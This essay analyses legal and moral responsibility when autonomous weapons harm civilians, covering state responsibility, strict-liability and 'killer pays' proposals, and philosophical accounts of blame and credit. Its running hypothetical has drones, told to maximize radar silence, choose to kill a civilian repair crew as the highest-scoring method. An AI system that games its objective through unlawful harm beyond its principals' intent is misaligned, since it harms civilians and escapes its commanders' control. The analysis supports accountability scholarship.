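Article 51 of the Protocol forbids making civilians the object of attack. On the first reading, the drones made the crew the object of an attack, so the state broke the rule, whatever anyone believed or intended. Scholars who favour this reading point out that the Protocol adds the word "wilfully" when it lists attacks on civilians among the most serious war crimes, which would be unnecessary if the basic rule already required intent. Switzerland has similarly said of autonomous weapons that states remain responsible for unlawful acts that result from malfunctions or unexpected outcomes.

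On the second reading, directing an attack at civilians implies some intent, so an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach. Pacholska finds modest support for this in case law and in the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States. This reading also fits the principle, from the post-war trial of the German general Lothar Rendulic, that judges should assess a commander's decision on the facts as they appeared to him.

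The best authority for the second reading is the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, because it had the rare task of deciding whether states had broken the law of war. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed considerable civilian property, but found no evidence that Eritrea had deliberately targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully, for instance by attacking indiscriminately. It also declined to hold Ethiopia responsible for bombing damage at six civilian sites, which it attributed partly to "regrettable errors of targeting and of delivery". In a 2017 ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the High Court in London described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians", but that remark was arguably incidental to the decision.

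A weaker argument for the second reading relies on *ex gratia* payments, which states make to victims without admitting a legal duty. Some scholars infer from these payments that states regard mistaken attacks on civilians as lawful. Pacholska replies that states also make them to victims of obvious violations, so the payments do not show that a state considers an attack lawful.

Pacholska illustrates the difference with an invented military base. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach it carrying machetes for protection, and they ignore its lights and warnings. A computer flags them as a threat, human sentries agree, and the commander orders fire. If the commander could not feasibly have done more to check, the state has arguably committed no breach. In a second version, a fully autonomous gun fires without anyone checking. Pacholska holds that the state has then breached the principles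 of precaution and distinction, since the force skipped feasible steps to verify the target.

The radar case is closer to the second version, and in one respect it is worse, because nobody mistook the repair crew for soldiers. The second reading excuses mistakes about the target, but the commander's mistake was about her weapon. She could still argue that she reasonably believed the drones would attack only lawful targets, but that would be hard to defend given how few limits she had set. The state is therefore probably responsible on both readings, for the killings on the first and for the launch on the second.

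The choice of reading could still affect what the families receive. A state must repair only the injury that its wrongful act caused. If the wrong was a careless weapons review, the state could argue that a careful review would not have revealed the risk of the attack either. Bo and colleagues add that lawyers have no clear standard for what counts as failing to carry out a review.

### When the state was careful

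Suppose the state had reviewed the drones thoroughly and limited them tightly, and they had still killed civilians in a way no reasonable person would have expected. On the second reading there is no breach, and the state owes nothing. If a captain had knowingly done the same thing, the state would have owed full reparation. A state could thus reduce its responsibility by replacing a soldier with a machine. This is a strong reason to prefer the first reading when a weapon attacks people it has correctly identified as civilians, or to close the gap in another way.

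Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons as agents of the state. In a 1949 opinion on injuries to United Nations staff, the International Court of Justice defined an agent of the organization as any person "through whom it acts". Pacholska thinks this definition could extend to objects. The state would then answer directly for the weapon's conduct, without anyone having to show that the commander did wrong. This would be fairer to a commander who used a reviewed weapon in the conditions for which engineers had tested it. She says nobody has applied the law this way, and leaves open how rules written for human organs would apply to machines. Her proposal covers only learning systems that can change their own rules of operation, so it might exclude the radar drones, which need not learn.

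Courts could instead require states to take more care. Diego Mauri, a lawyer at the University of Florence, discusses this option in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*. In *Kotilainen and Others v Finland* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights considered the case of a gunman who killed ten people at a school. It found no real and immediate risk to the victims that the authorities should have known about, but still held Finland responsible because a special duty of diligence should have led the authorities to confiscate his gun. Mauri thinks courts could extend this reasoning to autonomous weapons, though he thinks this would strain existing law. The extended duty would also not bind the United States, Israel, China or Russia, which do not accept the jurisdiction of such courts.

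### War torts and "killer pays"

Other proposals would make states pay without proof of fault. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) borrows from tort law, which requires people who injure others to compensate them. A war tort is a serious violation of the law of war that makes a state responsible, whether or not anyone committed a crime. Crootof argues that states should be strictly liable for war torts by their autonomous weapons, meaning liable even if everyone took reasonable care.

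One practical reason she gives is that victims could almost never prove that a particular programmer or commander had been careless, or that the carelessness caused their injury. Domestic courts already apply strict liability to some defective products for this reason. They also apply it to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as keeping an animal with dangerous habits.

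The other reason for strict liability is that it gives a state an incentive to launch less often, as well as to take care. Suppose, with invented figures, that one launch in 1,000 kills civilians unlawfully despite every reasonable precaution, and that compensation averages $5 million for each such launch. If the state pays only when it is at fault, it pays nothing for those deaths, however often it launches. Under strict liability, each launch has an expected cost of $5,000. Strict liability also gives the state a reason to protect its weapons from hackers, because it would pay for the harm a hacked weapon did.

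Mauri calls his proposal "killer pays", after the rule in environmental law that the polluter pays. He wants a treaty with two parts. If a state broke the law of war intentionally or carelessly, the ordinary rules of responsibility would apply, along with strict standards for testing. If it had taken all the required care and the weapon still attacked civilians, the state would owe compensation although it had done nothing unlawful.

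The proposals treat attacks that break no rule differently. Crootof's war torts are violations. A court that accepted the second reading of distinction might therefore find no war tort in an attack that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, unless it judged the weapon's conduct separately from its users'. Mauri's treaty would cover the attack on either reading, so it is the safer design for victims.

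### Satellites and an airliner

According to Mauri, outer space is the only field in which states have accepted liability without fault for themselves. Under the 1972 convention on damage by space objects, a state that launches a satellite is "absolutely liable" for damage it does on the ground or to aircraft in flight. If the satellite hits another state's spacecraft in orbit, liability depends on fault. Mauri explains that both parties in orbit chose a dangerous activity, whereas people on the ground did not. By the same reasoning, an armed force might be strictly liable to electricity workers but not to enemy soldiers.

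The best-known claim under the convention concerns Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor that came down over northern Canada in 1978. In a negotiated settlement, the Soviet Union paid half of what Canada claimed and did not expressly acknowledge liability. Mauri says there has been almost no other practice under the convention, so the evidence that it works is mainly this settlement.

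No such treaty applied when the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard, 66 of them children. Crootof writes that the ship's Aegis combat system had mislabelled the airliner as an F-14 fighter, and that the crew authorized the system to fire despite data suggesting that the aircraft was no threat. Iran sued in the International Court of Justice, and the United States disputed the court's jurisdiction. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million, without admitting fault.

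In both settlements the state paid without admitting liability, although only one of the claims rested on strict liability. The convention may have strengthened Canada's position in the negotiations, but one case is not enough to establish that it did.

### Consent, licence and standing

The most obvious objection to a treaty is that states would not sign it. Crootof replies that states already pay compensation and that their real fear is moral blame. The United States offered to compensate the families of those aboard Flight 655 soon after the attack, but rejected Iran's description of the attack as an atrocity. It also paid about $32 million to civilians in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and early 2007. A term for wrongs that are not crimes might make it easier for states to accept responsibility. This is plausible, but a state that makes voluntary payments chooses whom to pay and how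 much, and a treaty would take that choice away. Mauri concedes that the first states to use these weapons might not join.

A second worry is that states could treat compensation for killing civilians as a licence to kill them. Crootof quotes a legal scholar's summary that tort law "prices, while criminal law prohibits". Strict liability works like the penalty in a weapon's objective. If silencing the radar is worth more to the state than the compensation, having to pay will not deter it. If investigators trace only one killing in ten to the drones, the expected cost in the earlier example falls from $5,000 a launch to $500. Both proposals leave the existing prohibitions in place, so a state that knowingly relaunched the drones would be breaking the law even if it paid. This answers the worry, but only if someone finds out what the state knew.

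Victims may also have no way to bring a claim. Under the commission's articles, the right to invoke a state's responsibility belongs to other states, and state immunity usually prevents one country's courts from judging another's military acts. The repair crew's families would have to rely on their own government, which might trade their claims away in a peace settlement. Suing the manufacturer is not a reliable alternative. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists immunity for military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles. Mauri proposes a claims commission to which individuals could apply directly. The space convention is a poor model for this because only states can use its procedure.

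Both proposals still require proof that an autonomous weapon did the killing. If strict liability applied only to autonomous weapons, a state could avoid paying by saying that a soldier had chosen the target and made an honest mistake. A rule covering all civilians whom an armed force kills by mistake would remove the incentive to say this, but would be much more expensive.

### Payment and blame

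Strict liability would settle who pays and give states a reason to use these weapons sparingly. It would not settle whether the commander did wrong, since the state would owe the same amount whether she had been reckless or careful. It would also give the families less than a finding of breach would, because a state that has broken the law may also have to acknowledge the breach or apologize, and promise not to repeat it.

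Automatic payment could make blame harder to establish, because a state that pays regardless of fault has less need to investigate. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring the state to disclose the weapon's objective, limits and logs to the claims commission when it pays.

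## Philosophical arguments on owning an attack that nobody foresaw

Compensation can reach the repair crew's families without anyone deciding whether the commander did wrong. Many philosophers reject the responsibility gap and hold that she, or the people around her, can also be morally responsible. Most of them had in mind an accident that any officer can picture, in which a weapon mistakes a surrendering soldier or a civilian lorry for a target. The radar case instead raises the harder question of who, if anyone, is responsible for a harm that nobody foresaw, which Porter (2021) takes up in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*.

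### What the commander controlled

Matthias and Sparrow both assume that people are not responsible for what they did not control. Some philosophers accept this but argue that the commander did have control. On one definition, she controls an outcome if she can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome occurs if and only if she gives it. Suppose she sends a weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and it bombs a particular depot. She controlled whether there was a machine in the region that might bomb things, but not whether it bombed that depot, because in a slightly different situation it would have bombed something else.

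A man who runs a machine that kills one of two captives at random doesn't control which one dies, but we would still hold him responsible for the death. By the same reasoning, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the risk she created, whether the weapon made a mistake or pursued an unlawful aim.

The radar case meets this definition better than the accidents philosophers usually discuss. A weapon that misidentifies targets does so occasionally, but the drones would have killed a repair crew in almost any similar week, because killing one scored far more than leaving it alone. If the commander had kept the drones on the ground, they would have killed nobody. She did not control which crew died, but whether a crew died depended on her order about as closely as the radars' silence did.

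If she isn't responsible, it must be because of what she didn't know. Defenders of the argument from control treat this as a separate condition and say less about it. They point out that every commander knows that mistakes happen, and that people whose decisions put lives at risk have a greater duty to find out what might go wrong. This is enough to make a commander responsible when a weapon misidentifies a lorry, but not in the radar case, because the attack on the crew wasn't a mistake.

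### The start button

Calderonio (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Start Button Problem*, which argues that every program needs somebody to start it and give it a purpose, and that it can't refuse. A person woken by an alarm clock can stay in bed, but once somebody presses an automated factory's start button, the factory runs until it finishes or fails. Calderonio infers that a machine performs no actions of its own, however much it adapts, so it cannot take over the responsibility of the person who started it.

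This gives him an answer to Sparrow's comparison with parents and grown children, because children eventually act without their parents, whereas a machine needs a person to start it every time. He also notes that someone who delegates a task normally hands over responsibility for it, but not if the other party had no choice about accepting, and a machine never has that choice.

In the case of the aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers, Calderonio argues that the commander chose to activate the weapon and could at least foresee that it "may make errors in accomplishing the goal". The drones, however, achieved their goal without error. Calderonio also imagines a car factory whose robots find a part missing and redesign the car to do without it. He concedes that holding the person who pressed the button entirely responsible "may be too much", because that person could neither foresee nor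 control the result. The drones' case is much closer to the factory than to a weapon that hits the wrong man.

Activating a system is also not enough to make someone responsible for what it does, since the executive in Matthias's lift presumably pressed a button too. Whether pressing a button is blameworthy depends on what the person knew, or should have known, might follow. The commander's choice to launch therefore makes her responsible for the attack on the crew only if she should have foreseen something sufficiently like it.

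### Foreseeing a kind of harm

Courts have had to decide what counts as similar enough. In negligence law, a careless person is usually liable only for harm of a kind that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Two British decisions from the early 1960s show how much liability depends on the way a court describes the kind of harm.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole unattended under a tent, with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went to explore. A lamp fell into the hole, the paraffin vaporized and exploded, and the boy suffered severe burns. Nobody could reasonably have expected an explosion. The House of Lords still held the defendants liable, because they should have expected a child to burn himself on an unattended lamp, and it didn't matter that the burns happened in a surprising way.

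In *Doughty v Turner*, a factory worker knocked an asbestos-cement cover into a vat of molten chemicals. The fall itself did no harm, but a minute or two later the heat set off a chemical change in the cover, and the liquid erupted and burned a man standing nearby. Nobody at the factory knew this could happen. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not liable. A splash may have been foreseeable, but the judges treated the eruption as a different kind of accident.

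Both victims suffered burns. The injured man in *Doughty* might have won if the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", and the boy in *Hughes* might have lost if the judges in that case had described it as "burns from an exploding lamp".

A later case suggests how to choose the description. In *Jolley v Sutton*, a council had left a rotting boat beside a block of flats. Two teenagers jacked it up to repair it, and it fell on one of them and paralysed him. The Court of Appeal thought the council should have foreseen that a child might fall through the planks, but not this accident. In 2000 the House of Lords disagreed. Lord Hoffmann explained that the harm need only fit a foreseeable general description, which comes from the risk the defendant should have guarded against. Here the risk was that children would meddle with the boat and get hurt. The council admitted that it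 should have removed the boat anyway, so guarding against this wider risk would have cost it no more.

The commander's responsibility depends on the same choice.

| Description of the harm | Could she have foreseen it? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Some unlawful killing | Yes, as in any war | Everyone who deploys any weapon or soldier is responsible |
| Civilians hit by mistake | Yes | It doesn't cover the attack, because the drones identified the crew correctly |
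| Attacks on people whose work keeps a radar running | Probably, if she had asked what would raise the score | She is responsible |
| Attacks on electricity workers | Only if she had thought about the grid | Almost no deployer is responsible |
| An attack on this crew at this substation | No | Nobody is responsible for this or any other unplanned harm |

"Some unlawful killing" is too broad because it gives her no reason to treat these drones differently from an infantry company. "Attacks on electricity workers" is too narrow because the victims' trade did not affect the drones' score. In another district the drones might have attacked the drivers who bring fuel for the radars' generators, and the commander there would have an equally good excuse.

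A good description of an attack should identify what made the weapon dangerous and point to a precaution. "Attacks on people whose work keeps a radar running" does both. The weapon was dangerous because its objective rewarded keeping the radar silent for longer by any means, and the precaution would have been to forbid attacks on anything outside a list of military targets. This would have protected both the fuel drivers and the repair crew, even if nobody had foreseen an attack on either.

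When a planner searches many possible plans, it can be nearly certain that it will find an unlawful one but impossible to predict which. If responsibility required foreseeing the particular plan, people who used planners that compared more plans would have a better excuse, even though those planners were more likely to do harm. This supports requiring only that the user could foresee the general kind of harm.

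The commander could still appeal to *Doughty*. She had foreseen a stray missile but not what the drones did, just as the factory could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption. But nobody at the factory knew how the cover behaved when heated, whereas researchers had already published many examples of systems that met their objectives in unwelcome ways before she launched the drones. It is less clear whether an ordinary officer should have known about that research, but her reviewers and the designers certainly should have.

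Hindsight is the main danger in defining the kind of harm after the fact, because almost any harm looks predictable when described at the right level of generality. An inquiry could reduce this danger by giving the original order, a map and the drones' manual to officers who hadn't heard about the attack, and asking them what might go wrong. If half of them mentioned attacks on people who maintain the radars or their power supply, the commander should have thought of that risk too. If only one in fifty did, blaming her would be unfair.

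### Risk within a tolerated level

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, begin with engineering instead of foresight. Public authorities decide how reliable a bridge must be, which Simpson and Müller call its tolerance level, by weighing its cost and value against the danger it poses. The driver is to blame if a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge with a five-ton limit, and the engineer is to blame if the bridge falls because he or she put too much sand in the concrete. If it falls after rain so heavy that it is expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

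Simpson and Müller argue that officials should set a weapon's tolerance level, engineers should build to it and commanders should stay within the stated conditions of use. Anyone who fails in this is to blame for the unjust killings that result. Simpson and Müller accept that some deaths may remain for which nobody is to blame, which they call the "permissible malfunction blameworthiness gap", but they reject the wider gap that Sparrow describes. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, whom nobody can fairly blame. They reply that the adults who arm a child are plainly responsible for the killings that follow. Someone who gives a learner driver the keys to a car and walks away is negligent in the same way.

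They set two conditions on the tolerance level. The weapon must endanger the other side's civilians less than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. The radar drones fail the second condition, because their cameras had recognised the repair crew as civilians and a filter forbidding attacks on identified civilians would have prevented the attack. On this account somebody is to blame for leaving the filter out, even though nobody foresaw an attack on a repair crew. If officials required such a filter, the engineers are to blame. Otherwise the officials are. The commander is to blame only if she broke the conditions of use, or perhaps if she knew that nobody had set any.

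The first condition is complicated because a weapon can reduce the total risk while increasing it for a few people. Suppose a bombing campaign by human pilots would expose each of the district's 100,000 civilians to a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, so that about ten would die. The drones lower the risk to 1 in 50,000 for nearly everyone but raise it to 1 in 50 for the 200 people who repair the grid. About six would die, two from the general population and four from the repair crews.

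Simpson and Müller would not accept this simply because six is less than ten. They adopt the philosopher James Lenman's principle that anyone who imposes a risk must be able to justify it to each person who bears it. The electricity workers, whose risk has risen 200-fold, could reasonably refuse to accept it. An optimizing weapon is especially likely to concentrate risk in this way, because it focuses on the people whose deaths serve its objective.

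The deaths that they regard as blameless are also malfunctions. They suggest that it might be permissible to deploy robots that attack, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants. It doesn't follow that a robot may knowingly kill one civilian among every 100 targets because his death is helpful. So the commander can't defend the attack on the grounds that the drones' overall error rate was within the tolerated limit.

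### Accepting responsibility in advance

Another approach is to permit the use of an autonomous weapon only if someone accepts responsibility in advance for any of its actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. *A Moral Bind?* (2023) discusses a proposal of this kind by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who call it a "moral gambit" because the person hopes that nothing terrible will happen but agrees to take the blame if it does. Other philosophers have described a similar arrangement as a blank cheque, which a person of high standing signs in return for the prestige of an office.

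Agreeing to take responsibility can create a duty, but it doesn't make a person blameworthy, because blame is a judgment on what she did and why. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan has to pay if the friend doesn't, however surprising the default. But if an officer signs to accept responsibility for a weapon that any careful officer would have launched, her signature doesn't make her careless when the weapon kills a repair crew. Taddeo and Blanchard want the blame to be a fair assessment of the person's character as well as one she accepts, and a signature can't make it fair. She may still deserve blame for taking the risk if she staked other people's lives on a weapon she didn't understand.

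Taddeo and Blanchard think this gamble is permissible with non-lethal weapons but not with lethal ones. They classify weapons by the purpose of their use, so a system sent to destroy equipment can count as non-lethal even if it happens to kill. The commander who sent the drones to silence radars could have argued that her mission was against equipment. But a mission's purpose is a poor guide to whether an optimizing weapon will kill people, because the software may calculate that killing them serves the purpose best.

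In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) suggests a more demanding form of advance acceptance. Patients can write an advance care directive saying which treatments they want if they later become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would similarly record what a weapon may do when events move too fast or too slowly for people to supervise it. Officers would first work through the decisions in simulation, at a pace they could follow.

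Devitt holds that a person isn't morally responsible for an outcome she couldn't have foreseen. The directive therefore helps by improving an officer's foresight, whereas a blank cheque tries to make her responsible without it. An officer who has authorised attacks on radar trucks hasn't authorised attacks on repair crews, just as a patient who has agreed to a ventilator hasn't agreed to surgery that nobody mentioned. If the drones attacked a crew anyway, the directive would at least show that they had gone beyond what she accepted.

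### Responsibility shared among several people

Miller (2025) holds that the politicians and commanders who deploy a weapon are responsible for the unjust harm it does if they knew, or should have known, that its effects were unpredictable. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share the responsibility. He calls this collective responsibility, meaning that each person is individually responsible for the outcome, jointly with the others, and not that a separate entity such as the army is responsible. On this view, responsibility need not divide into shares that add up to a whole, whereas in Tibebu and Shemtaga's model it does, and each person's share is limited to what she could have predicted.

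Miller's account rests on joint action, in which several people each do their part to achieve a shared end. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study the video from a drone, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. They are jointly responsible for the killing because they all worked towards it. The people behind the radar drones shared the end of silencing the radars, but none of them was trying to kill electricity workers. Joint action therefore explains why they are all responsible for the launch, but to hold them responsible for the deaths, Miller has to rely on what they should have known.

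Miller argues that those who deployed the weapon should have known it was unpredictable. This is a better reply to the commander's plea of ignorance than the remark that errors are foreseeable. She didn't know that the drones would attack a repair crew, but she did know that they would choose their own methods and that she couldn't predict them. Someone who knows she is ignorant of something on which lives depend has a reason to find out more or hold back. Miller appeals to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should use restraint with technologies whose dangers they do not yet understand.

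The principle alone would forbid too much, since nobody fully understands any complicated weapon. Miller makes the verdict depend on circumstances such as how much damage the weapon can do, how far it can travel, whether it keeps learning during a mission and how close civilians are. The drones carried enough explosive to destroy a substation and spent a week over an inhabited district, so the commander had much more reason for caution than with a single short-range drone over empty trenches. Miller would also prohibit weapons that nobody can override once they are active, which would rule out the drones while they were out of contact.

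Institutions can also create responsibility where there was none. An armed force could appoint an officer whose duty is to ask, before every launch, which unlawful acts would raise the weapon's score. An officer who doesn't ask has failed in a clear duty, and nobody needs to prove that the commander should have thought of repair crews. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly looks to the chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among decision-makers at different levels. He concludes that the weapon's creators and its civilian and military superiors can bear responsibility. Each of them may assume that somebody else has checked. Naming one officer for each check reduces that risk, provided that the officer has the time and authority to stop a launch.

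### What the critics say

Sparrow anticipated part of the argument from control by distinguishing control from reliability. A child assassin may be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height, but the adult who sends the child still doesn't control him, because the child can choose. So Sparrow wouldn't accept that the commander controlled the drones just because they would kill a crew in almost every similar week. The comparison with the child works only if the drones choose in something like the way a child does. Simpson and Müller conjecture that people stay responsible as long as a machine can't decide on its own ends. The drones got their end from their orders and had no means of revising it.

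Sparrow also compares autonomous weapons to anti-personnel mines. He argues that when an army lays mines, nobody takes responsibility for deciding who gets killed. A commander who is responsible only for a risk seems to be in the same position, because she decided that some people might die, but not which people. That is a good reason not to use such weapons among civilians, but it doesn't excuse someone who has used one, just as it doesn't excuse someone who lays mines on the path to a school.

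Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of military technology, raises a different objection, which she calls the strategic robot problem. Armies choose targets through a long process in which commanders set objectives and their staffs work out which targets would advance those objectives and which to attack first. A weapon that does this itself is exercising strategic judgement, and Roff argues that giving it that work undermines the chain of command. The choice between a truck, a substation and a crew was a strategic judgement, because it determined whether the commander was fighting the enemy's radars or the district's civilians.

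The objection is a serious problem for Schulzke, who can distribute responsibility among superiors only if they still make the decisions the hierarchy assigns to them. It helps the commander less. If deciding how to fight was her job, she did wrong by handing that decision over without limits, and it would have been just as wrong if the drones had attacked only trucks. One can therefore blame her without showing that she foresaw the attack, but only for neglecting her duty, not for the deaths.

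Some critics would add that blame for a risk is too light. Families of people killed deliberately may not be satisfied to hear that an officer took an excessive risk. Such blame also doesn't depend on the outcome. If a second commander had launched identical drones over a similar district in a week when no crew came to the substation, she would deserve the same blame because she would have taken the same risk.

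One reply is that outcomes do affect blame. People blame a drunk driver who kills a child more than one who gets home safely, although the difference between them is luck. Philosophers disagree about whether this judgment is justified or only understandable. A more convincing reply accepts that the two commanders are equally to blame, but holds that the one whose drones killed people has further duties to particular people. That explains why the families have a claim on her that they don't have on the other commander.

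The complaint that the blame is too light has more force when each risk is small. Suppose 1,000 commanders each launch a weapon with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a crew unlawfully. At least one such killing is likely, yet each commander may have taken a risk that was reasonable by itself. The official who authorised all 1,000 launches could expect about one killing, so he deserves more blame than any one commander.

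### Blame, repair and answers

Miller warns that being responsible is not the same as being blameworthy or liable, and separating these resolves some of the disagreement. The commander may owe the families an explanation, owe them something to repair the harm, or deserve blame, each under different conditions.

The duty to answer is the easiest to establish. A surgeon whose patient dies in a well-run operation has to explain to the family what she did, though nobody blames her. The arguments from control and activation show that the commander has this duty because she chose to launch, whether or not she could have foreseen the attack. Sparrow holds that relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. The commander can explain why she launched the drones, but the reason they attacked the crew can be found only in their logs, so she also has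 a duty to preserve and disclose the logs.

Her explanation might include the alternatives she had. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, holds that the moral burden must stay with the people who decide when and how to use force, but also that a commander who refuses to use artificial intelligence that could reduce civilian harm may have dirty hands too. If the only other way to silence the radars was a bombing raid that would probably have killed ten civilians, the families should hear that. The lack of a safer alternative wouldn't justify an attack on civilians, but it could justify some of the risk she took.

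The duty to repair harm doesn't require blame either. Simpson and Müller draw a comparison with a company that sells a malaria drug knowing that it will make a few patients hallucinate. The company may owe those patients compensation even though it was right to sell the drug. This supports making the state pay for unforeseen attacks, since it chose to use the weapon and gained from it. The commander has a smaller duty, which is to apologise, report the attack and ground the drones until someone has fixed them.

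Whether she is to blame still depends on what she should have foreseen, and neither her choice to launch nor a promise made in advance can substitute for that. She gave the drones no list of targets and let them fly for a week over an inhabited district, so she can probably be blamed for carelessly taking the kind of risk that killed the crew, though not for murder. If she had launched a well-tested weapon within tight limits, and it had still used an unlawful method that nobody could reasonably have expected, she would owe the families an explanation but deserve no blame. The officials and engineers who approved "maximize radar silence" probably deserve more blame than she does, because they had more time and better access to the research on what such objectives can produce.

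## Credit and blame for a machine's solution

The commander might be less keen to stress how little she knew of the drones' plans if they had done something brilliant. If they had detected that the radar crews switched off their radars whenever they lost contact with headquarters, and had destroyed an unmanned army radio mast to cut that contact, the radars would have been silent for 2,400 minutes and nobody would have died. Neither she nor the programmers had thought of the mast, but her superiors would probably commend her, and she would probably accept.

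According to the symmetry argument, she can't then refuse the blame for the repair crew. The same order and the same search produced both results, and she was equally ignorant of both methods, so her ignorance shouldn't excuse her from blame if it doesn't disqualify her from credit. This argument applies especially to armies that decorate officers for results, as Colombia's did.

### Move 37

The best-known brilliant move by a machine came in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a Go program made by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game astonished experts and helped AlphaGo win that game. Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and admitted that winning four games had surprised the company too. AlphaGo had studied thousands of expert games and then improved by playing against itself, so no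 programmer had supplied the move.

Much of the praise for the move went to the program. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* quotes Lee as saying that he had thought the program was merely a machine until he saw the move, and that "Surely, AlphaGo is creative". The program also received the highest professional ranking, 9 dan. Two games later, Lee won with a move that Google rated equally unlikely, and he clearly deserved the credit for it.

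AlphaGo's makers received prizes for building a program that could find such moves, not for finding the moves themselves. Silicon Republic reports that IJCAI, an international conference on artificial intelligence, honoured AlphaGo with its first Marvin Minsky Medal and praised its "brilliant combination" of older and newer techniques. David Silver, who led the team, won the 2019 ACM Prize in Computing for "breakthrough advances in computer game-playing", according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Congratulations to the 2019 ACM Prize in Computing recipient David Silver!*

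This suggests a more careful version of the symmetry argument. DeepMind's engineers deserved praise for their program's general ability, though they could not have predicted the particular move. Similarly, people could blame the commander and the designers for using a weapon with a general tendency to find unlawful methods, though none of them predicted the attack on the crew. But this version no longer shows that the commander is responsible for that attack, and it leaves open whether she should have known about the tendency.

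### Whether the credit is deserved

Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, argue that AlphaGo's programmers were "not, in any meaningful sense, responsible" for its specific successful moves. They use "achievement gap" for cases where automation produces something valuable that no person can claim as an achievement, and they present it as the inverse of the responsibility gap.

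Some philosophers judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's causal contribution, the effort, time or attention she put in, and whether she acted voluntarily. Her contribution must not depend too much on luck. A lottery winner would not be rich if she hadn't bought the ticket, but her wealth isn't an achievement because it depended too much on luck.

The commander in the radio mast case acted voluntarily, and the radars' silence was valuable. Her causal contribution looks large on one measure described in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018), which goes on to propose a different one. The first measure gives each person a score of 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's action made the difference. Without the commander's launch the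 radars would have stayed on, so *N* is 0 and she scores 1. She also scores 1 for the deaths of the repair crew.

Douer and Meyer think this measure is of limited use to designers because it assesses one known outcome after the fact, whereas theirs averages over many possible outcomes. When they apply theirs to autonomous weapons, the human's share of causal responsibility is often low, even if the human has major tasks. Neither measure depends on whether the outcome is good or bad, so as far as causation goes, credit and blame are symmetrical.

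Her claim to credit is weaker once we consider luck and effort. She can take some credit for the silence, since the drones would have achieved it in most weeks, but the radio mast wasn't her idea and she did nothing to find it.

A defender of the responsibility gap could therefore reverse the symmetry argument and say that because the commander deserves no credit for the method, she deserves no blame for it either. Critics of Danaher and Nyholm's achievement gap thesis would dispute that she deserves no credit. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a strong version of the thesis from a weak one, on which automation may produce only the appearance of a gap. *Workplace automation without achievement gaps* argues that the thesis rests on "several conceptual ambiguities". Both papers are about jobs, but if their doubts carry over to weapons, the commander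 keeps more of her credit and the original argument for blaming her regains some force.

Even then, the argument would apply only to people who claim credit. A commander who turned down the commendation and said the mast was the software's idea could consistently refuse the blame as well. But what she owes the repair crew's families can't depend on whether she accepts credit.

### Skill and carelessness

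The reversed argument fails if credit and blame have different conditions. In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, a paper about text written by language models, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue that they do. Someone who causes harm through recklessness or negligence can deserve blame without having intended it, whereas credit requires some effort, talent or sacrifice. A person who publishes a generated article without checking it may therefore deserve blame if it does harm but little credit if it does good. Danaher and Nyholm co-wrote the paper, so they evidently don't think that a lack of achievement means nobody is to blame.

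This asymmetric version applies to a commander. The law requires her to take precautions before an attack, but not to be brilliant. If she neglects the precautions, she is to blame for that neglect even if the drones came up with the plan entirely on their own. If the drones find a clever lawful method, she may deserve credit only for a sensible launch. Even with this asymmetry, whether she was careless depends on what she should have foreseen.

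Part of the symmetry argument still holds as a point about evidence. If she accepts the commendation and explains that she chose these drones because they find methods her staff would miss, she admits that she expected them to use methods nobody had checked. If the next mission kills a repair crew, she can hardly say that she took the drones for ordinary weapons. The same remark in a planning meeting would count against her just as much, even without a commendation. A brochure promising solutions that no human would think of would also count against the manufacturer, since it could not have known that all of them were lawful.

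### How people assign credit and blame

Experiments on ordinary people's judgments also show an asymmetry, though the most famous one doesn't involve a machine. In a 2003 study, the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked people about a company chairman who approves a profitable programme after hearing that it will harm the environment, and says he doesn't care about the harm. Most people said he harmed the environment intentionally. When the programme would instead help the environment, and the chairman cared just as little, most said he did not help it intentionally.

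The chairman had been told what would happen, so the result applies best to a commander who launches the drones after a warning. People would probably say that she killed the crew intentionally, even if she only wanted to silence the radars, though a court might disagree. The experiment suggests much less about a commander who had no warning.

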